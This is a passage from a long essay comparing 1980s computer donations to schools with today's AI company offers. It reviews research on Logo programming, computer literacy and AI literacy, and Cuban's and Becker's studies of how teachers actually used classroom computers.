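| Hewlett-Packard | 640 | 6% |
| Kaypro | 450 | 4% |
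| IBM | 420 | 4% |
| Commodore | 320 | 3% |
| Atari | 54 | 0.5% |

Apple spread its gift across as many schools as it could by giving each school a single computer. Unless a school had other computers or bought more, it could do little more than let pupils take turns. Hewlett-Packard began with only 14 high schools but gave each ten computers, ten printers and some software, enough for a whole class to work in small groups.

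Someone from each school had to take training before the Apple computer arrived. Apple left the training to its dealers and promised them a free computer for every 50 schools they trained. Sessions lasted from an hour to a day, according to a report from the time cited in Hack Education, a history of education technology. One Los Angeles dealer trained about 35 teachers in 80 minutes. Tom Lester, who ran computer training for a school district near Sacramento, was "frightened" of what the giveaway might do, because the trainers sometimes knew only a day's worth more than the people they taught.

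Under the California law, companies gave $25.2 million in hardware and $4.1 million in training, support and cash for software, so about one dollar in seven paid for anything other than machines. Ethel Teisch, a school computing specialist in Miami, wanted as much spent on training as on computers. Her district had bought over $1 million worth of computers because the bulk price was so low, and many then sat idle. The Senate Finance Committee's *1983-84 Miscellaneous Tax Bills, II* (1983), the record of a hearing on two later versions of the tax break, includes the local newspaper's story about this. Both versions would have required donors to train at least one staff member for each computer.

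### What Tandy and IBM gave

In March 1983 Tandy's chairman, John Roach, offered 23 hours of free instruction to one teacher from every school in the country, with more for schools that showed a serious interest. *Computer Firms Offer Aid to Schools* (Euchner, 1983) reports Roach's claim that this would cost "in excess of $100 million", or around $1,000 per school. Roach said the biggest problem for schools was finding teachers who knew the technology. This was also a problem for Tandy, because a school without such teachers had little reason to buy a computer. Standing next to Roach at the announcement, Education Secretary Terrel Bell said he didn't want to "sound like a commercial" and then praised the plan.

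In the same week, IBM promised 1,500 computers to schools and training centres in New York, California and Florida, at a cost of $8 million. It chose those states because it had large operations there. A year later it announced a $12 million programme to supply about 2,000 more computers to 130 schools in 26 mostly urban districts. All the schools received federal money for disadvantaged pupils. *I.B.M. Will Donate 2,000 Computers to Schools* (Bridgman, 1984) describes the four-week teacher courses that came with the computers. Both programmes supplied about 15 computers per site, which was much closer to Hewlett-Packard's approach than to Apple's.

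IBM got the special credit only for gifts in California. Elsewhere, it gave computers away with no more than the ordinary deduction, which weakens the case that schools needed the Apple bill. But IBM was many times Apple's size and reached a few hundred schools rather than 100,000.

### What AI companies offer

AI companies have no machines to give away, but they do pay for the computing power that pupils and teachers use. The main offers come from companies that schools already know, and from newer ones trying to get in:

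- Google, which already gave schools Gemini free, has promised Gemini for Education to every American high school and offered students a free year of AI Pro, its paid plan.
- OpenAI has made agreements with some districts to let teachers use ChatGPT Edu, a version that does not use teachers' or pupils' data to train its models. It is free for an initial period of about a year.
- Microsoft, which already sells software to many schools, has run workshops where teachers practise with its Copilot chatbot.
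- Anthropic announced online lessons in the summer of 2026 to teach teachers to use Claude. Since it bars minors from Claude, teachers are its only way into a school.

Natasha Singer, a New York Times reporter who has covered school technology for more than a decade, described most of these offers in Fresh Air's *Understanding the tech giants' oversized influence in American schools* (2026). A district owns the computers it is given, though it has to pay to keep them working. When a free year of a chatbot ends, the district must start paying or give up a tool its teachers have already built into their lessons.

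Even a free chatbot takes a careful district a lot of work to adopt. Miami-Dade, the third-largest district in the country, spent months testing the Google, Microsoft and OpenAI products, partly by typing awful things into them to see how they responded. It chose Gemini, trained more than 1,000 teachers and gave the chatbot to over 100,000 high-school pupils. Los Angeles took a bigger risk with Ed, its own AI platform. In PBS's *Schools Race to Keep Pace with AI in the Classroom* (2026), Singer recalls that the startup behind Ed soon proved unable to do the job, and that the Justice Department then charged it with defrauding investors. School officials who remember this will probably find it safer to choose Google or Microsoft next time, whatever the merits of their chatbots.

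### The teachers' union makes a deal

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, announced a national academy to train teachers in AI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic put up $23 million, about $13 per member. Even before adjusting for inflation, that is less than a quarter of what Tandy said it would spend in 1983. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, argued that teachers had to catch up because pupils were already using chatbots. She also expected the deal to give teachers "a seat at the table" while the companies developed their products.

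Singer sat in on one of the union's workshops in New York. Teachers learned about privacy and security, and used AI to write lesson plans, emails to parents and songs about their subjects. She thought the workshop was useful but noticed it left out the harder questions pupils should ask about AI.

Some members thought the union had sold out. Lois Weiner, a retired education professor, said in The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn*, "We aren't sitting at the table. We're the meal." When Singer raised the conflict of interest, Weingarten conceded that some of the companies were "in it for profit" and that teachers had a fundamentally different goal.

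Less than a year later, Weingarten said in a speech in Washington that she had mistaken technology that keeps children hooked for technology that would improve learning. She asked elementary schools not to use AI with pupils, though she still wanted teachers to master the tools. The companies' money evidently did not stop her from speaking out, but it had paid for a programme that taught teachers to use their products.

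### Washington changes sides

The federal government had no settled view of computer donations in the 1980s. The Treasury called the Apple bill a subsidy for one industry, while the education secretary promoted Tandy's training. According to *An Apple (II) for Teacher*, the Reagan administration later came to support the bill because private gifts might help it replace federal spending on schools.

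The second Trump administration has been much more consistent. In April 2025 the White House issued an executive order, "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth". The order described AI as crucial to the country's economy and called for schools to teach it from kindergarten through high school and work it into every subject. The White House then asked companies to pledge money, technology and teacher training. Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM and Meta were among those that did. Singer pointed out that very few of the signatories were educational organisations.

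Chapoton objected in 1982 that a tax break would let manufacturers decide which schools got computers and what kind. The pledge leaves companies with much the same freedom, and the White House treats this as an advantage. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, spoke about Google's offer to every high school at a meeting of the White House task force on AI education that Melania Trump hosted.

But the executive order does not control American schools, which answer mainly to states and local boards. Sixteen months after the order, New York and Los Angeles suspended most of their pupils' use of AI. The order's practical force comes from federal grants and from the companies it encouraged.

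### Have companies decided what children learn?

Singer's book *Coding Kids* (2026) argues that the companies' influence goes well beyond sales. She interviewed more than 100 people in education and technology, read hundreds of school, government and company documents, and concluded that a few very large companies had shaped "nearly every step of the education supply chain".

Google's Chromebooks made up 59% of the mobile devices that suppliers shipped to American schools in 2025. Technology companies also pay for teacher training and sometimes run it, and Singer compares these workshops to the seminars that drug companies put on for doctors. Apple and Microsoft each offer high schools a free computer science course that uses the company's own product. Apple's teaches Swift, its language for writing iPhone apps, and Microsoft's uses its game Minecraft. Singer observes that no arms manufacturer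 has its own branded physics course. Google and Microsoft also funded Code.org, a nonprofit that persuaded dozens of states to pass laws in favour of computer science.

Singer's best evidence that this changed what pupils learn is that schools neglected data science. The subject would teach children to judge statistics in the news or the results of a medical trial, using plenty of mathematics and some programming. Singer thinks schools went "hog wild" for coding instead because no trillion-dollar company was campaigning for data science. She sees something similar in "AI literacy", which schools are now supposed to teach. When she asks companies what they mean by it, they sometimes describe only knowing how to use their own chatbot.

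Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended the companies' role, telling Singer that philanthropy was doing this work because the public sector had failed to. He agreed that public education should not work this way, but thought it was much better than nothing. Maggie Johnson, who runs Google's charitable arm, said the company had supplied free coding materials to millions of underserved pupils. Smith also accepted that schools should teach data science, but Singer replied that the industry had still pushed the subject that suited it.

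Computer science teachers are uneasy as well. Bryan Twarek of the Computer Science Teachers Association said that industry does not drive curriculum decisions in other disciplines and probably shouldn't in his. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the association's biggest donors.

Singer shows convincingly that companies paid for and wrote a good deal of what schools use. It is harder to show what schools would have taught otherwise. Companies met little resistance in the early 1980s. Lawrence Lipsitz, an editor in the field, said in 1983 that he no longer met teachers who wanted to keep computers out of schools. Large buyers can also resist companies, as New York has. Estonia's government found that most high-school pupils were using ordinary chatbots, and asked OpenAI for a version in Estonian that responds to pupils with questions instead of doing the work for them. The government decided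 how this version should behave, though some pupils find it ridiculous.

### Customers, sales and belief

Companies might give technology to schools to win future customers, to increase sales now, or because they believe it will help children, and any of these motives can lead to the same gift.

Jobs was open about wanting future customers. He told the senators that Apple had an "enlightened self-interest" and expected to benefit in the long term, because children who learned to drive would buy more cars than children who didn't. Singer says Google, Apple and Microsoft are also seeking future customers today. In Singer's account, a child who learns on one company's system may stay with it for life and bring the family along, which matters more to the company than selling any single school laptop.

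Immediate sales were important too. Schools brought in at least a fifth of Apple's revenue in 1982, and American schools now spend more than $30 billion a year on hardware and software. A school with one free Apple had a reason to buy another, because the software and the teacher's training would carry over. One San Francisco dealer who gave free training told Uston that acquainting people with the machines was "bound to increase sales". OpenAI's free year for teachers looks like an ordinary trial offer of this kind.

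Jobs also seems to have believed in the product. He had fallen in love with computers at the age of ten or eleven, when he saw a terminal at a NASA research centre. He thought that if every school had one computer, some of the children would find it and it would change their lives. That would explain why he was content with a single machine per school, although the plan also introduced Apple to the largest number of future buyers.

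The companies' motives are clearer from the detailed terms of the gifts than from the gifts themselves. Only commercial interest can explain why Tandy's bill specified disk drives that the Apple II lacked, or why Apple would not go ahead nationally while a court could ask whether its gift was really advertising. Senator John Danforth, who supported the tax break, didn't think the commercial motive mattered. He told Jobs that a policy could be good for both a business and the country, and he worried more about Japan's lead in technology.

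Microsoft has paid for research that could hurt its sales, which makes it a useful test of whether companies believe in the technology they sell to schools. One study it funded, with Cambridge University Press, found that pupils who used a chatbot to help them read a passage understood and remembered less than pupils who took notes by hand. A company that cared only about selling Copilot would have had little reason to pay for such a study. But Microsoft still urges teachers in its marketing to prepare children for a future driven by AI.

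## What were pupils meant to learn, and did the skill last?

Microsoft advises preparing children for a future driven by AI, and people said much the same about computers in the early 1980s. Helen Giuliano worked for a school district in New York's South Bronx where every child was poor enough to get a free lunch. In Time's *Portents of Future Learning*, she argued that her pupils already started behind in reading and writing, so schools shouldn't let them fall behind in computer literacy too. Her argument was hard to dispute, even though people hadn't agreed on what computer literacy was.

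### A phrase that nobody could define

Arthur Luehrmann made the most careful case for teaching pupils to use computers themselves. Luehrmann (1972) tells a story about pupils who have written lessons read aloud to them but never learn to read or write. In one ending, their classes get better test results at about a quarter of the cost. Luehrmann called this the sad ending because the pupils still can't read. His objection to using computers only as teachers would therefore stand even if the computers taught very well.

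Luehrmann wanted pupils to use computers within ordinary subjects, for example to simulate an ecosystem, search a database in social studies or analyse laboratory measurements. He also asked how long people who knew nothing about computers would be employable once some schools were producing thousands of people who knew about them.

Andrew Molnar also claimed to have coined "computer literacy". He directed computing programmes at the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. ASCD's *Mad Rushes Into the Future* (1996), a fierce critique of the school computing business, quotes an interview in which Molnar admitted that "the reason we selected [it] was because nobody could define it". The foundation was paying for many unconnected projects, and Molnar wanted a term broad enough to cover them all. Etherington's *Computer Literacy* (2018) quotes a milder version, in which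 Molnar says several writers tried to define the phrase but never reached a consensus.

"Computer literacy" was a useful label for officials assembling a budget, but it was too vague to help a teacher plan a lesson. *Beyond Computer Literacy* (D'Ignazio, 1983) describes a survey which found that most secondary schools with computers in 1983 used them to teach programming. But a typical computer literacy course also included typing, drill programs, word processing and general facts about computers, according to *Computer Lessons*. The teacher was often a science teacher with a little extra training.

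People disagreed about the purpose too. Beverly Hunter, a programmer who had moved into education, reported the view that children needed computer literacy as "a matter of self-defense", so that machines would not control them. Al Gore, then a congressman, worried more about jobs and warned of "a generation of occupational misfits".

### The advice changes every two years

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Teachers and Technology* (1995) includes Henry Jay Becker's list of what experts had told teachers to do with computers.

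| Year | Advice to teachers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Teach programming in BASIC | It comes with the computer |
| 1984 | Teach programming in Logo | It teaches pupils to think, not just to program |
| 1986 | Use drill-and-practice systems | They suit each pupil's pace and raise test scores |
| 1988 | Teach word processing | Pupils should use computers as adults do |
| 1990 | Use tools for particular subjects, such as history databases | Computers should fit the existing curriculum |
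| 1992 | Have pupils make multimedia presentations | Pupils learn best by making things for an audience |
| 1994 | Use the internet | Pupils should be part of the real world |

The ASCD article reprints the list with 1983 as the date for BASIC. Either way, a child who started school in the early 1980s could have encountered all seven ideas before graduating, if the school had kept up. Most schools changed much more slowly, but the time they spent on programming in computer literacy lessons fell by a third between 1989 and 1992.

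Some of the advice is still sound. Adults still use word processors and the internet. Typing, which schools had taught long before microcomputers, was probably the most widely useful part of a computer literacy course. The advice to teach BASIC had the weakest justification and was out of date within two years. The reason for teaching Logo was much more ambitious, and researchers could test it.

### What a child does in Logo

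A child using Logo steers a small marker on the screen, called a turtle, which draws a line as it moves. FORWARD 100 moves it 100 steps, and RIGHT 90 turns it through a right angle. Doing both four times makes a square:

REPEAT 4 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 90]

To draw a triangle with equal sides, a child may try turns of 60 degrees, because that is the size of each corner. The turtle then draws three sides of a hexagon. It needs to turn 120 degrees each time, because the turn is measured from the direction it was already heading. The child can see that the drawing is wrong, change the number and try again, which programmers call debugging. Once the triangle works, the child can name the commands and reuse them, perhaps to draw the roof of a house.

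Drawing shapes in Logo can teach some geometry. In *Research on Logo*, a review published by the Logo Foundation, Clements and Meredith (1992) describe a first grader who had drawn several upright rectangles and then wanted to draw a tilted one. The child hesitated at each corner before discovering that the same turns worked.

Seymour Papert, the MIT mathematician who led Logo's development, expected it to do much more than improve children's geometry. In his 1980 book *Mindstorms*, he argued that children who had to explain every step to a computer would learn about their own thinking, mainly by exploring, "without deliberate or organized teaching". But many schools bought Logo because their computer literacy courses had to include some programming. By 1986 Papert's company had sold 150,000 copies for the Apple II alone.

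### Did it improve children's thinking?

Papert's claim depended on transfer, which means using something learned in one task to do better at another. Teachers had once made the same claim for Latin, and the psychologist Edward Thorndike thought he had disproved it in the 1920s. Roy Pea and Midian Kurland, researchers at Bank Street College in New York, tested whether Logo improved children's planning, since programmers have to plan.

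*Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (Pea and Kurland, 1984) reports two studies at a private school in Manhattan. In the first, 32 children worked out the shortest route for one person to do six classroom chores. Half came from classes whose pupils averaged about 30 hours of Logo programming that year. Each child traced a route on a map of an imaginary classroom and could keep improving the route. A good plan combined parts of different chores, such as wiping a table and pushing in its chairs on the same visit.

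The children did this twice, four months apart. The table shows the average scores for their final plans. The shortest possible route scored 100, but an adjustment for forgotten chores could raise a score slightly above that.

| Group | First session | Four months later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 8–9, Logo | 70.1 | 86.4 | 16.3 |
| Aged 8–9, no Logo | 46.8 | 67.4 | 20.6 |
| Aged 11–12, Logo | 96.2 | 107.3 | 11.1 |
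| Aged 11–12, no Logo | 80.5 | 100.0 | 19.5 |

The Logo pupils scored higher both times, but with only eight children in each row, the differences were not statistically significant. Pea and Kurland had also picked Logo pupils who were already spending a lot of time on it, so these pupils may have been keener to begin with. The pupils without Logo improved more between the sessions, although the older Logo pupils had little room left to improve.

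A year later, Pea and Kurland made the task much more like programming. Children used a computer to plan the chores for a robot, with commands such as WALK TO THE SHELF and PICK UP THE SPONGE. The computer rejected impossible commands and reported how long each plan would take. Half of the 64 children had learned Logo, this time with more direct teaching.

On the third attempt, the Logo pupils' plans took the robot an average of 1,162 seconds, and the other pupils' plans took 1,135. The best possible time was about 900. The 27-second difference could easily be due to chance. The times varied enough that Logo could still have had a modest benefit, of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, but the study found no sign of one, even on a task designed to give programmers an advantage.

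These findings surprised people. Pea told Education Week (1983) that everyone talked about children learning thinking skills "just by programming in Logo", an assumption his studies contradicted.

### Why other experiments found gains

Clements and Gullo (1984) reported more encouraging results in *Effects of computer programming on young children's cognition*. They randomly assigned 18 first graders to 12 weeks of either programming or computer-assisted instruction. The children who programmed did better on tests of reflectiveness and of producing varied ideas. They were also better at noticing when they hadn't understood something and at describing directions. The two groups did equally well on general measures of cognitive development.

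Both groups used computers, so the excitement of having one probably doesn't explain the result. But with only nine children in each group, a difference has to be about 1 SD to be statistically significant, so the significant gains are likely to be overestimates. Describing directions is also very close to what a child does with the turtle, so improving at it is little evidence of better thinking in general.

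A larger trial, described in *Metacomponential Development in a Logo Programming Environment* (1990), randomly assigned 48 third graders to 26 weeks of Logo or a control group. The Logo pupils scored higher overall on executive processing, which includes working out what a problem requires and checking their own progress.

The conflicting results probably have two main causes. First, the researchers measured different skills. Ordinary schoolwork already gives children practice in planning, so Logo may add little to it. Children get less practice in checking their own reasoning, which they must do constantly when debugging. In one test described by Clements and Meredith, Albert is 6 and his sister is three times as old. When he is 10, he wrongly concludes that she is 30. Pupils were asked how old she will be when he is 12. Those who had used Logo were more likely to spot his mistake and correctly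 answer 24.

The other cause is teaching. In the studies that found better checking, teachers explained the strategies pupils were using and showed where else those strategies would work. Pea and Kurland thought the lack of such teaching was the most likely reason for their own results. In their view, Papert had told teachers not to teach but had not told them what to do instead. Clements and Meredith cite a study in which pupils who practised problem-solving strategies without a computer did better than pupils left to explore Logo.

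*A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills* (Kurland, Pea and colleagues, 1986) found that many high-school pupils still had only a rudimentary understanding of programming after two years of lessons. Pupils who understood so little were unlikely to be able to apply programming skills to other subjects.

Reviews that combine many experiments have found more favorable results for programming. Clements and Meredith cite one which found that pupils with programming experience scored about 16 percentile points higher on problem-solving tests, or roughly 0.4 SD. A much larger meta-analysis by Ronny Scherer and colleagues in 2019 combined 105 studies and found an average gain of 0.49 SD. The gain was larger on tasks close to programming, and smallest for literacy and general school achievement. Learning to program can therefore help with some other kinds of thinking,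 especially when somebody teaches the connection. This is much less than Papert promised, and it doesn't support leaving children to explore the Logo turtle on their own.

### Programming fades, then returns as coding

By 2002, schools had largely given up teaching ordinary pupils to program, according to Luehrmann's *Should the computer teach the student…* (2002). Luehrmann put much of the blame on VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program. Pupils had worked hard to learn to write programs that sorted data and printed tables, and they reasonably asked what the point of programming was when a spreadsheet could do the same work in a minute.

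Luehrmann thought most programming teachers lacked a good answer. His was that a short program can show whether someone understands an idea. His students at Dartmouth had shown they understood Newton's laws by writing 10 or 20 lines of code to plot an orbit. But a school could teach this way only if its physics teacher could program, and few could. Luehrmann also blamed the Advanced Placement exam in computer science, which he had opposed in 1980, for turning programming into a subject for future computer scientists.

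Programming returned in the 2010s under the name "coding". Code.org, which led the campaign, held an annual Hour of Code to interest pupils in the subject. The campaign was more successful at getting schools to offer courses than at getting pupils to take them. *How to Get More Students Into Computer Science Classes* (Langreo, 2025) reports that 60% of public high schools offered basic computer science in 2024–25, but only 6.1% of eligible pupils were enrolled, down from 6.4% a year earlier. At that rate, at most about a quarter of pupils would take a course during four years of high school.

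Twelve states now require a computer science course for graduation. Enrolment there rose from 9% to 10.4%, which is still too low for every pupil to take a course within four years. Such requirements take time to have an effect, and about a quarter of the high schools in these states don't yet offer the subject.

Pat Yongpradit of Code.org cited data from Maryland showing that pupils who take computer science in high school are more likely to work in the field and earn more. But pupils who choose the subject probably liked computers already, so the course may not be the reason. Past earnings are also a poor guide to the jobs that pupils starting the course now will find. AI can write code on its own, and some high-school students have begun to wonder whether learning to code is still worthwhile.

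In June 2026 Code.org changed its name to CodeAI. Its chief executive, Karim Meghji, told Langreo that it would keep teaching coding but add more about AI and data (*Momentum Builds to Expand Coding Education to Learning About AI*, 2026). The Hour of Code had already become the Hour of AI. Much like Luehrmann, Meghji argues that pupils gain confidence and persistence by building something of their own, and that they need to understand code to judge what an AI produces. Spreadsheets did not make that argument less valid in the 1980s, but programming still disappeared from most pupils' timetables.

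### What AI literacy asks for

AI literacy is nearly as broad as computer literacy was. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, published a framework for pupils in 2024 with 12 competencies under four headings: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. CodeAI wants pupils to learn what happens between typing a prompt and getting a response. They would also train a model, see how different data change its output, and debate how AI affects society.

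Some of what schools teach about AI will date quickly. A pupil who learns where to find a feature in Gemini, or how to word a request for one version of ChatGPT, may have to learn it again when the product changes. Lists of what AI gets wrong also go out of date. In 2023 a teacher could sensibly tell pupils to look for extra fingers in AI-made pictures, but image generators soon got better at drawing hands.

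Justin Reich, the MIT researcher who calls AI an arrival technology, has seen schools make a similar mistake. In an essay republished by Stuff, a South African technology site, he recalls teaching pupils to search the web in 2003. Experts at the time recommended checklists such as the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). Pupils looked closely at a website for citations, proper formatting and an "about" page. Teachers also told them to avoid Wikipedia and to trust .org addresses more than .com ones.

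This advice seemed sensible, but according to Reich, the first peer-reviewed study to demonstrate an effective method appeared only in 2019. It found that novices who used the usual techniques were very bad at telling true from false, while experts left an unfamiliar page almost at once to see what other sources said about it. By then, schools had spent some 16 years teaching millions of pupils to study the page itself instead. Reich thinks current AI literacy frameworks have about as much evidence behind them as the CRAAP test had when it was new.

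Meghji would reply that knowledge of how AI works is more durable than tips for using it. A chatbot's language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. A false statement can be as likely as a true one, so the model can invent a book title that looks real. A pupil who understands this has a reason to check even a convincing reference, whichever company made the chatbot. As obvious mistakes disappear, this understanding becomes more useful than a list of typical errors.

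This is a good argument for teaching a few basic ideas, but technical knowledge can go out of date too. Meghji's computer science course covered memory management, which means controlling where a program keeps its data, and he says programmers no longer need to learn it. CodeAI may include lessons on the chips that run today's models, and those lessons could also become outdated.

A pupil who can explain why a model makes errors may still fail to catch one, just as a child could program a Logo turtle without becoming a better planner. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning classes to learn either how models produce errors or how to use a current chatbot. Both groups would then look for mistakes in answers from a product that neither had used, and repeat the exercise with another product a few years later.

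Most high-school pupils in New York will get 90 minutes of lessons on AI this year, a twentieth of the time that Pea and Kurland's pupils spent on Logo. That may be enough to teach them why a chatbot produces fake references and how to check a reference, but the Logo experiments give little reason to expect the lessons to improve their general judgment.

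## What did teachers and pupils do with the machines?

Schools argued at length about what pupils should learn from computers, but most pupils in the 1980s and 1990s spent very little time using them. Larry Cuban, a Stanford professor who had studied the history of American teaching back to the 1890s, wanted to know why computers had changed offices so much and classrooms so little.

### An hour a week

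By 1991 nearly every American school had computers, but the pupils who used them still did so for only a little over an hour a week. In his 1993 essay *Computers Meet Classroom*, Cuban put this at 4% of teaching time. Eleventh graders seldom used computers in academic subjects, and when they did, it was often to learn about computers.

People usually blamed a shortage of money, reluctant teachers, poor training or weak support from administrators. Cuban thought these explanations superficial. Film, radio and television had each gone through the same cycle of extravagant promises, limited use, disappointing studies and, finally, blame for the teachers.

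Cuban's explanation had two parts. The first was that most adults believe teaching means telling, learning means listening, and knowledge comes from teachers and books. The second was that schools sort children by age, divide the curriculum by grade and, for older pupils, cut the day into short lessons. Teachers gladly adopt a machine that suits these arrangements. The overhead projector took decades to spread, but by the 1990s most classrooms had one, because it let a teacher lecture to the whole class without turning round to write on the board.

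Cuban expected computers to change elementary schools slowly and high schools hardly at all. An elementary teacher had the same class for nearly 1,000 hours a year and could set some children to work at computers while teaching others. A high-school teacher saw each pupil for at most 200 hours a year and had to prepare pupils for outside examinations.

An article in The American Prospect in the mid-1990s disputed the comparison with film and radio, pointing out that teachers and pupils had wanted computers themselves, whereas administrators had imposed the earlier machines. Computers were also getting easier to use, and teachers could fit them to many subjects and teaching styles.

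### Two years in Silicon Valley

If a lack of equipment was the main obstacle, teachers in Silicon Valley should have used computers a lot. From 1998, Cuban and a team of graduate students spent two years visiting 11 schools, from preschool to college, between San Jose and San Francisco. They followed teachers and students through the day, interviewed them and gave them questionnaires.

Gottlieb's *This School Bytes!* quotes the main figures from the resulting book, *Oversold and Underused* (2001). Well over half of the teachers did not use computers in class, and fewer than 10% of those who did were serious users. That is fewer than 5% of all the teachers, which matches Cuban's finding that fewer than 5% routinely taught with a computer. Fewer than 5% of students had what Cuban called a "tech-heavy" experience at school.

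*Review of Oversold and Underused* (Lomicka, 2003) reports that the youngest children mostly used computers during "choice time", when they could pick from several activities. In the two high-school classrooms that Cuban studied most closely, the teacher had one computer and used it mainly to prepare lessons. *High Access and Low Use of Technologies in High School Classrooms* (Cuban, Kirkpatrick and Peck, 2001) found that teachers who used computers in class usually kept teaching as they had before.

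*The Technology Puzzle* (Cuban, 1999) estimated that about seven in ten American teachers had a computer at home and used it to prepare lessons and write to colleagues. At school, though, a typical high-school teacher taught five classes a day, each 50 to 55 minutes long, to perhaps 140 pupils. The machines crashed in the middle of lessons, and few schools could afford a technician. Experts changed their advice every few years, and hardly anyone asked teachers which machines to buy. Cuban thought that, under these conditions, a good teacher could sensibly decide not to use computers in class.

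TES reported that Cuban was drawn to the idea of a moratorium on buying school computers because it might startle people into discussing what the machines were for. He did not expect anyone to act on the idea.

### Why did teachers use computers so little?

Henry Jay Becker, who had counted school computers in the 1980s, tested Cuban's argument on a much larger sample. *Findings from the Teaching, Learning, and Computing Survey* (Becker, 2000) drew on questionnaires completed in 1998 by more than 4,000 teachers in over 1,100 schools. Becker called use frequent if a typical pupil had used a computer in class more than 20 times in about 30 weeks. By that standard, 24% of secondary English teachers had pupils use computers frequently, compared with about 17% in science, 13% in social studies and 11% in mathematics. These figures may overstate typical use, since Becker asked teachers about the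 class they were most satisfied with.

Cuban was therefore right that most teachers made little use of computers. But Becker found large differences between teachers, and several of these differences suggest that use depended partly on access and training, which Cuban had played down.

How often teachers used computers depended heavily on where the school put them. Secondary teachers with five to eight computers in their own classroom were twice as likely to use them frequently as teachers who took classes to a laboratory with at least 15. Becker gives the example of 12 science teachers who teach 60 classes between them and share a laboratory of 30 computers. Each class gets at most one turn every two weeks, which the teacher must book well in advance. With five computers in each classroom, pupils can look something up when they need to during a lesson, but the school has to buy 60 machines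 instead of 30.

Teachers' computer skills and beliefs about teaching also mattered. The quarter of teachers who knew most about computers had their pupils use three times as many types of software as the quarter who knew least. On beliefs, Becker asked whether teachers preferred to explain material step by step or to let pupils work ideas out through projects and discussion, an approach called constructivism. The table shows how use rose among teachers of academic subjects as more of these conditions were in place.

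| Teachers | Pupils used word processing in at least 10 lessons | Pupils used other software, except skill games, in at least 10 lessons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 28% |
| Most constructivist quarter | 44% | 37% |
| Most constructivist quarter, with five or more classroom computers and at least average computer skills | 76% | 56% |

These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A teacher who already likes teaching with computers will learn more about them and press the school to provide some. Only a randomised trial could show the effect of classroom computers alone and how much training adds to it.

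Becker's survey also supports part of Cuban's case. Teachers who covered a few topics in depth were twice as likely to use computers frequently as those who covered many (29% against 14%). Frequent use was also somewhat more common among teachers with lessons of 90 to 120 minutes than among those with ordinary lessons (19% against 15%). This gap probably understates the difference, because classes with long lessons met on perhaps half as many days and so had to use computers in a much larger share of their lessons to count as frequent users.

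Cuban wrote in Education Week in 1997 that fewer than 10% of Stanford's professors used the new technologies in class, even though they had plenty of computers, software and technical help. This is good evidence that equipment and support aren't enough. But it fits Cuban's argument about beliefs better than his argument about timetables, because professors share schoolteachers' habit of lecturing but teach far fewer classes than high-school teachers and have no state tests to prepare for.

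Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, and Michael Horn offered a third explanation in *Disrupting Class* (2008), written with Curtis Johnson. They argued that schools "crammed" computers into classrooms to improve slightly on what they already did, an argument Horn repeats in *Why edtech and AI will continue to disappoint in conventional classrooms* (2025). Cuban's description is similar, but he saw sense in the teachers' choices, while Christensen and Horn wanted schools to stop moving children through the curriculum by age.

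Horn's example is Teach to One, a mathematics programme designed to give each pupil work at the right level. Researchers on a federally funded evaluation found that schools did not run it as designed, because they were more concerned with covering each grade's material. This shows how an existing system can weaken a new tool, but not that schools without grade levels would do better. Testing that would require comparing the two kinds of school with similar pupils.

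### Apple's own classrooms

Apple had tried removing the shortage of computers altogether. In 1985 it began a project called Apple Classrooms of Tomorrow, in which each pupil and teacher in a handful of classrooms had two computers, one at school and one at home. Judith Sandholtz, Cathy Ringstaff and David Dwyer, who studied these classrooms, described five stages that teachers went through:

- **Entry:** the teacher is learning to use the computer.
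- **Adoption:** lessons stay traditional, with some explanation of how to use computers.
- **Adaptation:** lessons are still mostly traditional, but pupils get some class time to do their work on computers.
- **Appropriation:** the teacher uses computers regularly throughout the curriculum.
- **Invention:** the teacher finds new ways to teach, such as projects that combine several subjects.

Even with two computers each, teachers in the project began by giving the same lessons as before, and those who changed did so gradually. Critics dismissed the project as marketing. Apple did stand to gain from it, since schools that wanted to copy these classrooms would need many computers, though the findings were weak advertising for them. Cuban, who had no stake in selling computers, found the stages useful enough to apply in Silicon Valley. Lomicka notes that most elementary schools there had got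 no further than adoption and that few teachers anywhere had reached invention.

The more serious problem is that Apple's classrooms had far more equipment and attention than an ordinary school could expect. They could show what some teachers might eventually do with computers, but not what most teachers would do.

### What changed when computers became common

Cuban later returned to Las Montañas, one of his two high schools, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. When he first studied it in 1998–99, pupils used computers in a laboratory. By 2008 the school had a programme to give every pupil a laptop. In *A Researcher's Dilemma* (2012), Cuban reported that teachers and pupils used technology far more than before, though more in some subjects than in others. Teachers lectured with PowerPoint and showed video clips, and pupils took notes and filled in digital worksheets.

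More and better machines had led teachers to use them more often, as Becker would have predicted, but much of the teaching was still what Cuban would have predicted. This evidence comes from only one school, and computers had improved a lot in ten years. Spending had less effect in Louisville, Kentucky, which spent $30 million on school computers. In 2006 at least two-thirds of its teachers still did not use them regularly in lessons, according to EduTech Debate.

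Most teachers at Las Montañas told Cuban that they had changed how they worked, but what he saw looked familiar to him. He met the same discrepancy a few years later, when he observed 41 Silicon Valley classrooms in schools he had chosen because many teachers used technology. *Have Silicon Valley Teachers Using Technology Daily Altered Their Classroom Practice?* (Cuban, 2017) reports that 24 of the 37 teachers who answered his questions said their teaching had definitely changed. One mathematics teacher mentioned easier access to materials, exercises with immediate feedback, and more collaboration. By then Cuban agreed that such changes were meaningful, but he still did not expect technology to alter the basic structure of schooling.

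### Who got drill, and who got projects?

The average of an hour a week hid large differences between pupils. The Office of Technology Assessment, as summarised in Cuban's *The Truth About Technology* (1993), found that pupils from high-income families had far more access to school computers than those from low-income families. It also found that black pupils used them less than white pupils, especially in elementary schools, and that pupils whose first language was not English had even less access.

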